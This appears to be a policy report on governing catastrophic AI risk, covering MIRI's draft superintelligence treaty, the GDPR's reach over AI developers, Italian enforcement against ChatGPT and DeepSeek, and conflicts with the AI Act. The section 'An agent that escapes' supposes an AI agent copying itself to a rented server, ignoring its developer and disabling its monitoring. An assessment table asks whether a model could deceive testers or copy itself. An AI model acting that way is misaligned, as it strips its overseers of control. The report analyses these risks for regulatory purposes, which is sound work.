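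MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research. It would ban work that makes general-purpose models more capable or undermines verification, and require medium-sized training runs to use approved methods. It would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for intelligence agencies to watch where they work.

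The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to enforce. A new algorithm can start as a few pages of mathematics, and researchers may find it while working on something harmless. Inspectors will also learn less from counting researchers if AI systems begin to do the research, as the companies in the July letter believe they soon could. But without these restrictions, the treaty would only delay superintelligence until ordinary computers were enough to build it. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

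### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Miotti wants to borrow the "trust but verify" approach of nuclear agreements. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, seal containers, film storage rooms and wipe surfaces to check for radioactive particles. Like uranium, chips are physical, expensive and hard to make in secret, and they come from fewer suppliers than uranium does.

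The computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year, but the amount of material needed for a bomb does not. The International Atomic Energy Agency's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and no improvement in design could cut that to 25 grams. Few businesses need highly enriched uranium, while millions of customers use AI chips for ordinary work. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a finished training run leaves no physical trace outside the computer. And someone who steals a model can make unlimited copies of it, which is impossible with a warhead.

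The record of nuclear arms control is also mixed. Iraq hid a weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Other countries had time to respond in both cases, but they might not after a breach involving superintelligence. Miotti points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but fear of retaliation may explain that better than inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the two leading countries to give up what they are racing to build.

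### Who would control the enforcers

Any institution able to stop superintelligence everywhere would itself be powerful. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments would initially decide who could train large models, where most of the world's AI chips went and what some scientists could study. If another country refused to comply, the two governments could move from sanctions to unspecified means of disrupting its projects. These could include sabotage or air strikes, which might start a war. Both governments could also be tempted to keep these powers after the danger had passed, or to use them against economic rivals.

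Scher and colleagues argue that the present course risks a worse concentration of power than a treaty would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse of the treaty by keeping its powers narrow, sharing them among several countries and making their use public. Governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some scientific publications, and have not become dictatorships as a result.

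The reply that a treaty could prevent a dictatorship fits awkwardly with supporters' argument that nobody can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, no small group will rule through one, and the treaty's dangers have to be weighed mainly against the danger of losing control. The reply is stronger if one is unsure whether control is possible, because a treaty would guard against both dictatorship and loss of control. Even so, the new powers over chips and researchers would exist from the treaty's first day, to prevent a dictatorship that might never arise. Supporters could reduce this worry by giving countries other than the United States and China a real vote from the beginning, but agreement would then take longer.

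### What delay would cost

Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths. OpenAI says AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases, and a superintelligence might cure many that human researchers cannot. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. If superintelligence would have prevented one in ten of those deaths, 60 million people would die because of the delay.

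Those lives equal 0.75% of the eight billion people now alive, so on these assumptions the ban saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented half of all deaths, the threshold rises to 3.75 points. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 10% in its latest one. Halving a 5% risk would lower it by 2.5 points, which exceeds the first threshold but not the second, while halving a 10% risk would lower it by 5 points, which exceeds both. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger.

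Supporters of a ban also point out that narrow AI tools could provide some of the benefits in the meantime, though how many would depend on the exemptions. ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly more than MIRI's general limit, so a successor would need special permission. A system that reasons across chemistry, medicine and engineering might find cures that narrow models miss, but the treaty is designed to prevent that kind of general ability.

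The calculation depends on how much a treaty would reduce the risk, which is harder to estimate than the risk itself. If a hidden project built the same uncontrollable system ten years later, the delay would have given people ten more years of life, but it would also have let people die of curable diseases in the meantime. If researchers used those years to learn how to control such a system, the treaty could save everyone who was still alive.

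## What data-protection law can do about catastrophic risk

No treaty yet lets anyone halt a dangerous AI system, but Europe's data-protection authorities can order a company to stop processing personal data, as Italy's did with OpenAI in 2023. The GDPR grants this power to protect people from misuse of their data and does not mention catastrophic risk. The power can therefore help prevent a catastrophe only if the dangerous activity also involves personal data.

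### The GDPR's rules for AI models

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation collects, stores or uses personal data. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a new model, this is usually the developer. Unlike most AI safety laws, the GDPR has no threshold for computation or revenue, and it applies long before a model's release. A start-up that scrapes social media to train a small model for its own staff has the same basic duties as OpenAI. Article 3 extends these duties to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

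| Rule | Article | What it means for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | 6 | The developer needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", to use anyone's data |
| Purpose limitation | 5(1)(b) | It may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one |
| Data minimisation | 5(1)(c) | It may use only the data it needs for that purpose |
| Sensitive data | 9 | It may not use data about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception applies |
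| Automated decisions | 22 | With some exceptions, nobody has to accept a decision with legal or similarly serious effects that a machine made alone |
| Security | 32 | The developer must protect personal data in proportion to the risk |
| Impact assessment | 35 | It must assess high-risk processing before starting |
| Power to ban processing | 58(2)(f) | An authority may restrict or ban processing, temporarily or permanently |

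Developers of chatbots mostly rely on legitimate interest, because they can't ask for consent from everyone who has ever written something on the web. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explains the test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, such as better detection of cyberattacks. The developer must have no less intrusive way of pursuing it. People's rights must not outweigh it, which depends partly on whether they could have expected a company to use their posts in this way. A developer can improve its position by replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones before training.

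Purpose limitation is hard to apply to general-purpose models because no developer can list in advance everything people will do with one. The EDPB expects a developer to explain at least what type of model it is building, what the model should be able to do, and any known plans for its use.

Article 22 is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring human control of AI. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid the article by having a clerk approve every automated result.

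The impact assessment most resembles a requirement in an AI safety law. Article 35 requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk to "natural persons", which could include anyone a model might harm. But its list of required contents refers to risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the company processes. A developer could therefore complete the assessment without asking whether its model might help someone make a virus. If the assessment finds a high risk that the developer cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the developer to consult the authority before going ahead.

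A company that breaks the basic principles or disobeys an authority's order risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for failures of security or impact assessment is 2% or €10 million.

Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would state explicitly that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, examines the proposal.

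### Data-protection law outside the EU

The Council of Europe's Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, was the first binding treaty on data protection. More than 50 countries have joined it, including Argentina, Mexico, Morocco and Senegal. A 2018 protocol updates the treaty, and the updated version is known as Convention 108+. Convention 108+ gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind automated decisions about them, and requires controllers to examine the likely impact of their processing before they begin. It also covers national security, which the GDPR does not. States may make exceptions for their security services, but only where these are necessary and proportionate in a democracy, and the services' activities must be open to independent review. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect and still had fewer in 2025.

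Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. According to Gibson Dunn's *European Data Privacy Newsletter* (2026), the European Commission confirmed in December 2025 that British law still gives "essentially equivalent" protection. Brazil, China, India, Japan and South Korea also have national data-protection laws, and some of their authorities have acted against AI companies. In July 2024 Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, then lifted the order about two months later after Meta agreed to changes. The United States has no general federal data-protection law, so people there depend on state laws, rules for particular sectors and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

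### When a model itself contains personal data

No one can look up a name in a model's weights, but researchers have got language models to reproduce real people's phone numbers and addresses from the training data. If the weights contain personal data, then storing, selling or running the model counts as processing that data, so the GDPR applies. If they do not, the GDPR covers the training data and users' conversations but not the model.

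The EDPB concludes in its opinion that trained models are not always anonymous. A model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, plainly is not. Any other model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for every person in that data, that someone could extract their data directly from the weights or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident.

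An authority has to consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. It should also consider people who were never meant to have the model. A model that anyone can download therefore needs to withstand more attacks than a model that only employees can use. A filter on the model's answers may stop an ordinary user from obtaining a phone number, but it won't stop someone who has the weights. The developer must document its tests, but passing them proves only that the model resists the attacks the testers tried.

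The opinion conflicts with the position of Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, who had argued five months earlier that large language models do not store any personal data because their weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, criticised the opinion as vague, counting 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might". He expects national authorities to reach different conclusions as a result, so a model could be treated as anonymous in one country and as personal data in another.

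### What follows from unlawful training

If a developer trained a model on personal data without a lawful basis, a data-protection authority can fine the developer or restrict the processing. It can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully used data or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset. It can even order the developer to erase the model. Any such order must be proportionate, so the European Data Protection Board tells authorities to consider the risk to the people concerned, how serious the breach was, how much data it involved, and whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

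The effect of the original breach on later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the same company offers the model to customers, the breach counts against the company when an authority weighs its legitimate interest. If another company acquires the model, it must check appropriately how the developer obtained the data, and it can't plead ignorance if a court has already ruled against the developer. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful.

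American officials have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a frontier model would be one of the most drastic measures a regulator could take against an AI company, but it would be an almost arbitrary safety measure, because the order would depend on how the developer obtained the data rather than on how dangerous the model is. A harmless chatbot trained on stolen medical records might be deleted, while a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be if its developer had obtained the data lawfully.

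### Italy's actions against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data to other users. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR to restrict OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. It explained in a press release, reprinted in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected and appeared to have no legal basis for using the data to train its models. It added that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and that nothing kept young children from using it.

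OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the restriction if OpenAI met conditions by the end of the month, including rights for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data had helped train it (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

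The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training. It also found that OpenAI had failed to inform people properly, check users' ages or report the 2023 leak to the authority. In addition to the fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month public information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

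OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its EU base in one country answers mainly to that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally accused OpenAI. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by then. The judge ruled that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, because if a company's base changes before a final decision, the case moves to the new country's authority. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

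*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves an enforcement gap. A company can launch a product across Europe, open a subsidiary once complaints arrive, and wait while the files move to another country. As of March 2026, the fine was the only final GDPR decision that any European authority had issued on the launch of ChatGPT.

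The judgment also limits Italy's ability to repeat its 2023 order. An authority that is not the lead authority can still act in an emergency under Article 66, but its measures can last no more than three months.

DeepSeek had no base in the EU, so Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, could act on its own. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what it did with people's data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered a permanent restriction on processing their data. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists grounds including a failure to cooperate, a privacy policy available only in English, no clearly stated legal basis, no representative in the EU, and storage of data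 in China without the required safeguards. The order was still in force in March 2026, but it binds only DeepSeek, and anyone in Italy can download and run the company's open models.

None of the three Italian actions concerned catastrophic harm. The Garante did not test what DeepSeek's models could do, and had no reason to under the GDPR. Australia came somewhat closer the following week when it banned DeepSeek from government devices, citing an "unacceptable risk" to national security, according to Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance in the dust* (2025).

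Ireland's data-protection authority has achieved more by negotiation than Italy's did with its fine. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. Two months later it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers these successes but notes that they set no legal precedent.

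A regulator worried about a chatbot's dangers could look for a data-protection breach and use it to take the chatbot offline. It would have a fair chance of finding one in most chatbots. But a court could annul an order made for a purpose outside the GDPR, and the company could have the order lifted by curing the breach. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy this way, and it would have been entitled to do so even if the model had been able to design a nerve agent.

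### The case for relying on data-protection law

Some privacy specialists think governments already have much of the AI law they need. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI*, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna observes that the first "existential" legal challenges to large language models, meaning those that threatened the products' survival rather than humanity's, came under data-protection law. She does not think this was an accident, because legislators created data-protection law in the 1960s and 1970s in response to computers, automation and the idea of future "thinking machines". She thinks new AI laws risk failing if they do not build on it.

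In *More Speed, Less Haste*, McDougall (2023) argues that it would be quicker for Britain to start from its existing data-protection framework when regulating AI. He notes that AI is hard to define, and that a government that does nothing may later legislate in haste when a new application causes a panic. The GDPR avoids some weaknesses of newer AI laws, such as outdated compute thresholds and gaps in their coverage of internal use.

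Zanfir-Fortuna calls data-protection law a powerful tool, which is a weaker claim than saying it is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Defending the stronger claim requires showing that the law applies to the dangerous systems, that the duties it imposes address what makes them dangerous, and that an authority can stop them in time.

| Case | Does the GDPR apply? | Do its duties address the danger? | Can an authority stop it? |
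|---|---|---|---|
| A biology model trained only on protein sequences | No, apart from data about its users | No | No |
| Theft of a chatbot's weights | Only if the weights contain personal data | Partly, through the security duty | It can order better protection beforehand, but can't recover the weights |
| An agent that escapes its developer's oversight | Only where it handles personal data | Hardly | It can give orders to the developer, but not to the agent |
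| Mass profiling for political control | Yes, except for national-security work | Yes | Probably, if a company does it; much less certainly, if the government does |

#### A biology model trained on protein sequences

A model trained on protein sequences from bacteria, plants and viruses could help a skilled user design a more dangerous pathogen. None of these sequences relates to an identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to the training or the finished model. The EDPB's opinion also covers only models trained on personal data. The company that developed the model would still have to protect its customers' account details, but this would do little to stop someone who downloads the model anonymously from misusing it.

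If the company adds the genomes of hospital patients to find treatments for cancer, it now needs an exception to Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data, which includes genetic data, and probably an impact assessment. These heavy GDPR duties all come from the patients' genomes, although the viral proteins are the more likely source of a pandemic.

The developers of ESM3, a protein-design model, removed sequences from viruses and listed toxins from the training data for its open version as a precaution. No data-protection authority could have required this, because data minimisation obliges companies to leave out unnecessary personal data, not dangerous knowledge.

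#### Theft of a chatbot's weights

Developers train chatbots on web pages that contain many names, so the model weights may well contain personal data. If they do, Article 32 of the GDPR requires the developer to secure them with measures such as encryption and regular testing. The developer may also have to notify the data-protection authority if the weights are stolen. The duty to secure the weights applies whether or not the developer has released the model, and the same measures protect against thieves who want to use the model to write malware.

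A developer's GDPR duty to guard a model's weights would disappear if the developer made the model anonymous. Removing names from the training data does not make a model worse at finding flaws in software, so theft of the weights would be just as dangerous.

Even when the duty applies, the level of protection it requires depends on the risk that processing creates for people. A lawyer could argue that this risk includes deaths from a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model, because the GDPR's preamble mentions physical damage. But the preamble refers to harm that follows when personal data is lost, altered or disclosed, and a developer would reply that disclosing personal data did not harm the victims of a power cut caused by the attack. Authorities would probably accept security suited to a large customer database, which may be too weak to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

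#### An agent that escapes

When an AI agent copies itself to a rented server and stops responding to its developer, the loss of control does not itself breach data-protection law. The developer may have failed to keep personal data secure if the agent read people's emails on the way or if its weights contain personal data. But if the agent only wrote code and used computing time, there may be no breach.

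Article 22 covers decisions made without human involvement, but it gives a right to the person the decision affects, such as a loan applicant whose application a bank's software has rejected. It does not help when an AI agent decides to disable its monitoring, because that decision is not about any person.

The power to ban processing also has a practical limit, because a ban works only if somebody can carry it out. An authority could order the developer to shut down the systems it controls, which might be useful in the first hours. But if an agent is already running on machines that its developer can't reach, the authority can only punish the developer.

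#### Mass profiling and manipulation

Data-protection law is much stronger against the use of AI to watch and sort a population, because this requires personal data. Suppose a company offers a governing party a system that scores every citizen's loyalty from social-media posts, location records and purchases. Article 9 bars the use of data revealing political opinions unless an exception applies. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole dataset if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them. Purpose limitation would stop a supermarket from simply handing over its loyalty-card records. If officials relied on the scores to refuse people jobs or passports, Article 22 would apply too.

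Authorities have enforced these rules against a surveillance company. Săvulescu, a Romanian lawyer, describes how the American firm Clearview AI collected more than 20 billion images from the internet and sold a facial-recognition tool to police forces. In 2022, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in Italy. But Clearview has no office in the EU and has refused to accept that European authorities have jurisdiction over it.

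Data-protection law mainly addresses manipulation that uses personal data. A campaign needs such data to send each voter a message based on that voter's fears, or to fake a real politician's voice. The Garante (2026) warned users of tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, which can generate realistic fakes from people's voices or pictures. A government that spreads the same invented story to everyone needs no personal data, so the GDPR does little to restrict it.

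Data-protection law can also be enforced too late. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained data from up to 87 million Facebook users before the 2016 American election. Britain's data-protection authority fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the most allowed under the law in force when the violations happened.

Data-protection law constrains governments less than companies. The GDPR does not cover national security, police forces follow separate, looser rules, and Article 23 lets a country restrict people's rights by statute for reasons such as public safety. Any such restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and a court can strike it down, so a democratic government would face real obstacles. A government that meant to stay in power indefinitely could start by undermining the data-protection authority. Hungary ended its data-protection commissioner's term early when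 it replaced his office at the start of 2012. The Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, but by then he had been out of the post for more than two years.

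## Where data-protection and AI safety rules overlap and conflict

A company that releases a leading chatbot in the EU usually has to obey both the GDPR and the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk. Neither law overrides the other. *Recital 10* of the AI Act leaves existing data-protection law and the powers of its supervisory authorities unchanged.

| | GDPR | AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models |
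|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | People whose personal data an organisation processes | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| What triggers the duty | Any processing of personal data | Placing a model with high-impact capabilities on the market (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP) |
| Who bears it | The controller and, in part, companies that process data for it | The provider |
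| Who enforces it | National data-protection authorities | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher; 2% or €10 million for failures of security or impact assessment | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can individuals sue? | Yes, for court orders and compensation | Not under the Act itself, though consumer organisations can bring collective actions |

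The laws treat lawsuits differently because they have different purposes. Catalonia's data-protection authority, APDCAT, points out that the AI Act sets conditions for selling AI in the EU and, unlike the GDPR, does not aim to give citizens rights. If a leak exposes someone's conversations with a chatbot, that person can claim compensation under the GDPR. A family that lost someone to a weapon built with the chatbot's help would have to rely on product-liability or negligence law. Collective actions under the AI Act would not help them much, because these concern harm to consumers, and most victims of a pandemic caused by such a weapon would never have been customers.

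### Duties the two laws share

Security is the largest overlap. To comply with either the GDPR or the AI Act, a developer will encrypt the model's weights, limit which employees can access them and log that access. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, pairs the two laws' duties on security, record-keeping and risk assessment. It covers the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but similar pairs exist for the most capable models.

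Under the GDPR, a developer must record which personal data it uses, why, and who receives the data. The AI Act requires it to document where its training data came from and how it selected that data. One inventory of datasets can serve both purposes. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a 2026 conference that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help a company meet some of the GDPR's.

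Both laws also apply to foreign companies and generally require them to appoint a representative in the EU. DeepSeek's failure to do so was one of the grounds for Italy's 2025 order against it.

A company can have different roles under the two laws, though, as A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI #15* (2025) explains. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is normally the controller of its customers' data, while the developer remains the provider of the model.

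### One chatbot, two assessments

Suppose a developer with its EU base in Dublin plans to release a chatbot on 1 March 2027. It has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model on web pages and earlier users' conversations. That much computation brings the model under the systemic-risk rules, and the developer probably also needs a data-protection impact assessment because the training set contains personal data.

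Ireland's data-protection authority published its advice on such releases in September 2026, after supervising about 180 AI products. It wants at least eight weeks' notice, according to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), so the developer should contact it by 4 January. Contact is voluntary, and the authority does not approve products, but it may request a pause if the developer's documents make general claims of compliance without evidence.

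Under the code of practice, the developer must approve its safety framework by 15 February and send the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The data-protection assessment must begin much earlier, because training counts as processing and the GDPR requires the assessment before processing starts.

| Question | Data-protection assessment | Systemic-risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for, and who will use it? | Yes | Yes |
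| What data did the developer train it on? | Yes | Yes |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Yes, if they contain personal data | Yes |
| Can a user get past the safeguards? | Yes, to extract personal data | Yes, to obtain dangerous help |
| What has changed since release? | Yes | Yes |
| Did people expect a company to use their posts this way? | Yes | No |
| Can people object before training begins? | Yes | No |
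| How long will the developer keep conversations? | Yes | No |
| Could a novice use the model to make a virus? | No | Yes |
| Could the model deceive its testers or copy itself? | No | Yes |
| Which tier of capability has it reached, and with what safety margin? | No | Yes |

Even the questions that data-protection and AI safety rules share need separate answers, because a model could easily pass a test for one kind of failure and fail a test for the other. The same testers could run both tests in one session, but a data-protection specialist would worry if the model revealed a stranger's home address, and a weapons specialist would worry if it supplied a missing step in making a nerve agent.

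Lawyers have proposed combining assessments to save work. The closest official guidance concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which has its own category of systemic risk. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) conclude that a platform that finds such risks will probably also need a data-protection assessment. The law firm Hunton's summary, *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), describes integrating the two assessments where appropriate. This works well for platforms because their risks mostly involve users' data. But a chatbot's ability to explain virology does not involve personal data, so a combined assessment would still need a large section that a privacy specialist could not write.

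The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. Roccia reported in June 2026 that a draft could come soon, but no draft appears to have been published by early December.

The two assessments also affect each other. The developer might decide to scan every conversation to reduce the risk of weapons misuse. That scanning is new processing of personal data, so the developer would have to go back and assess its effect on privacy.

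### Scanning conversations for weapons requests

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice suggests monitoring what users ask for. But users' conversations with chatbots can include details of their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and the GDPR allows a company to use only the data it needs. The EU's ePrivacy Directive also protects the confidentiality of communications. It probably does not cover a person talking to a machine, but it could apply to a chatbot inside a messaging app. In 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary law so that messaging services could keep scanning for images of child abuse, but it has passed no similar law for detecting requests about weapons.

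A developer that scans conversations needs a legal basis under the GDPR. It could claim that Article 55 of the AI Act obliges it to scan. The EDPB accepts a similar argument for platforms' duty to protect children under the DSA, as long as the processing is necessary and proportionate, but the developer's argument is weaker because Article 55 does not mention scanning. Legitimate interest is probably a safer basis. In its report on the DSA consultation, the EDPB (2026) notes support for its view that platforms may rely on legitimate interest when they voluntarily search for illegal content. A developer can argue that preventing a biological attack is at least as strong an interest.

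Either way, the scanning has to be proportionate, which depends on how many innocent people it affects. Suppose Europeans have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot and ten of them are real attempts to build a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag about 100,000 innocent conversations a day, more than 10,000 for each real attempt it caught. If a second, more careful filter checked the flagged conversations, catching 95% of the real attempts and clearing 99% of the innocent conversations, staff would have to read about 1,000 a day, of which nine would be real attempts.

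OpenAI described a two-stage system of this kind in 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked whether they were dangerous. This design helps privacy because people read far fewer innocent conversations, though software still scans all of them.

Scanning is harder to justify when the developer only processes data on behalf of another company, such as the bank in the earlier example. The developer may then use the customers' conversations only on the bank's instructions. If it scans them for its own safety purposes, it becomes a controller for that scanning and needs its own legal basis. The two companies can agree on this in their contract, but the bank's customers must also be told.

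Safety filters will cost some innocent users their accounts. If software alone bans a virologist from a tool she needs for work, she may be able to use Article 22 of the GDPR to contest the decision and ask how the software reached it. But a full explanation would also teach attackers how to avoid the filter. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem involving trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that the company should give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would then decide how much the person could see. The same procedure could work for safety filters.

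### Keeping logs for investigations

Police may learn months after an attack that the attacker used a chatbot to plan it, and they will want to see the conversations. The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but it sets no period for conversations with a general-purpose model. IAPP warns that logs kept under the AI Act can make it harder for people to see, correct or erase their data.

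Developers keep user data for very different periods. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to erase a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. But if its software had flagged the conversation for breaking the rules, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. If users let Anthropic train on their conversations, it could keep them for five years. When customers built OpenAI's models into their own software, OpenAI normally kept their requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. If an attacker spread his preparations over three months without being flagged, a 30-day log would contain only the last third of his work.

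A longer log also creates risks, because other people may want to use it. In May 2025 an American judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted. The order lasted until September.

Lawyers usually suggest keeping different kinds of data for different periods. A developer can delete ordinary conversations quickly and store flagged ones for longer, replacing names with codes and restricting access to a few employees. The GDPR also lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the software detects a dangerous conversation at the time. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If monitoring gets worse, investigators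 will depend more on old logs, and developers will have a stronger argument for keeping everything.

### Checking who the customer is

A developer might offer biologists or security researchers a version of its model with fewer safeguards, but it would first need to verify their identities. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to verify a government-issued identity document before using certain advanced models in their own software. Under the GDPR, a developer should collect only the information needed for such a check and keep it no longer than necessary.

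In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which had been submitted to prove age. In its guidelines on the DSA, the EDPB advises platforms to avoid age checks that clearly identify a user and not to store the result permanently. This advice is harder to apply to dangerous AI tools, because a platform checking ages only needs to know that someone is an adult, while a developer may later have to tell the police who used its model to design a toxin.

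One solution is for a specialist company to check the document, tell the developer only that the customer passed, and reveal the customer's name if a court orders it to. The EU's digital identity wallets, which member states must offer by the end of 2026, could help because they let people prove one fact about themselves without showing the whole document.

Large computing orders raise fewer privacy problems because most of the buyers are companies, and the GDPR protects only individuals, such as the companies' directors and owners. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The AI Act contains no such duty, so a European cloud company doing the same would have to rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR. This is easier for banks because money-laundering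 law specifies whom they must identify and requires them to keep the documents for five years after the customer leaves. Legislators could write a similar rule for computing power.

### Giving evaluators real conversations

Independent evaluators would learn a lot from real conversations, which show how people get past a model's safeguards. But users wrote their messages to get answers, and the GDPR's purpose limitation principle restricts what else the developer can do with them. The GDPR normally treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable data-protection safeguards. It is less clear whether research in this sense includes the work of a company hired to test a product before release.

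The developer could instead anonymize the conversations, so that the GDPR no longer applies. The EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymization in July 2026. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that the same data can be anonymous for an independent recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone, yet remain personal data for a contractor working on the developer's instructions. An independent evaluator could therefore have more freedom than a contractor with the same file.

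But conversations are difficult to anonymise. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) lists three tests in the draft guidelines: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to a record elsewhere or draw a specific conclusion from it. A microbiologist who describes her equipment and complains about her supervisor has practically identified herself, even if the developer removes her name. If the developer also removes the description of her equipment, the evaluator may no longer be able to tell whether the request was dangerous.

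Evaluators could also search the conversations on the developer's own computers and take away only the totals. Clio, a related system that Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to group similar conversations and describe each group, leaving out groups small enough that they might identify someone. This approach helps spot a new jailbreak that thousands of people are trying, but it would probably miss one careful attacker.

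### Two regulators and two fines

The AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority, often Ireland's, supervises the use of personal data. Neither law has a rule for whose order would prevail if the AI Office told a developer to scan more conversations and the Irish authority told it to scan fewer. The developer would probably have to go to court.

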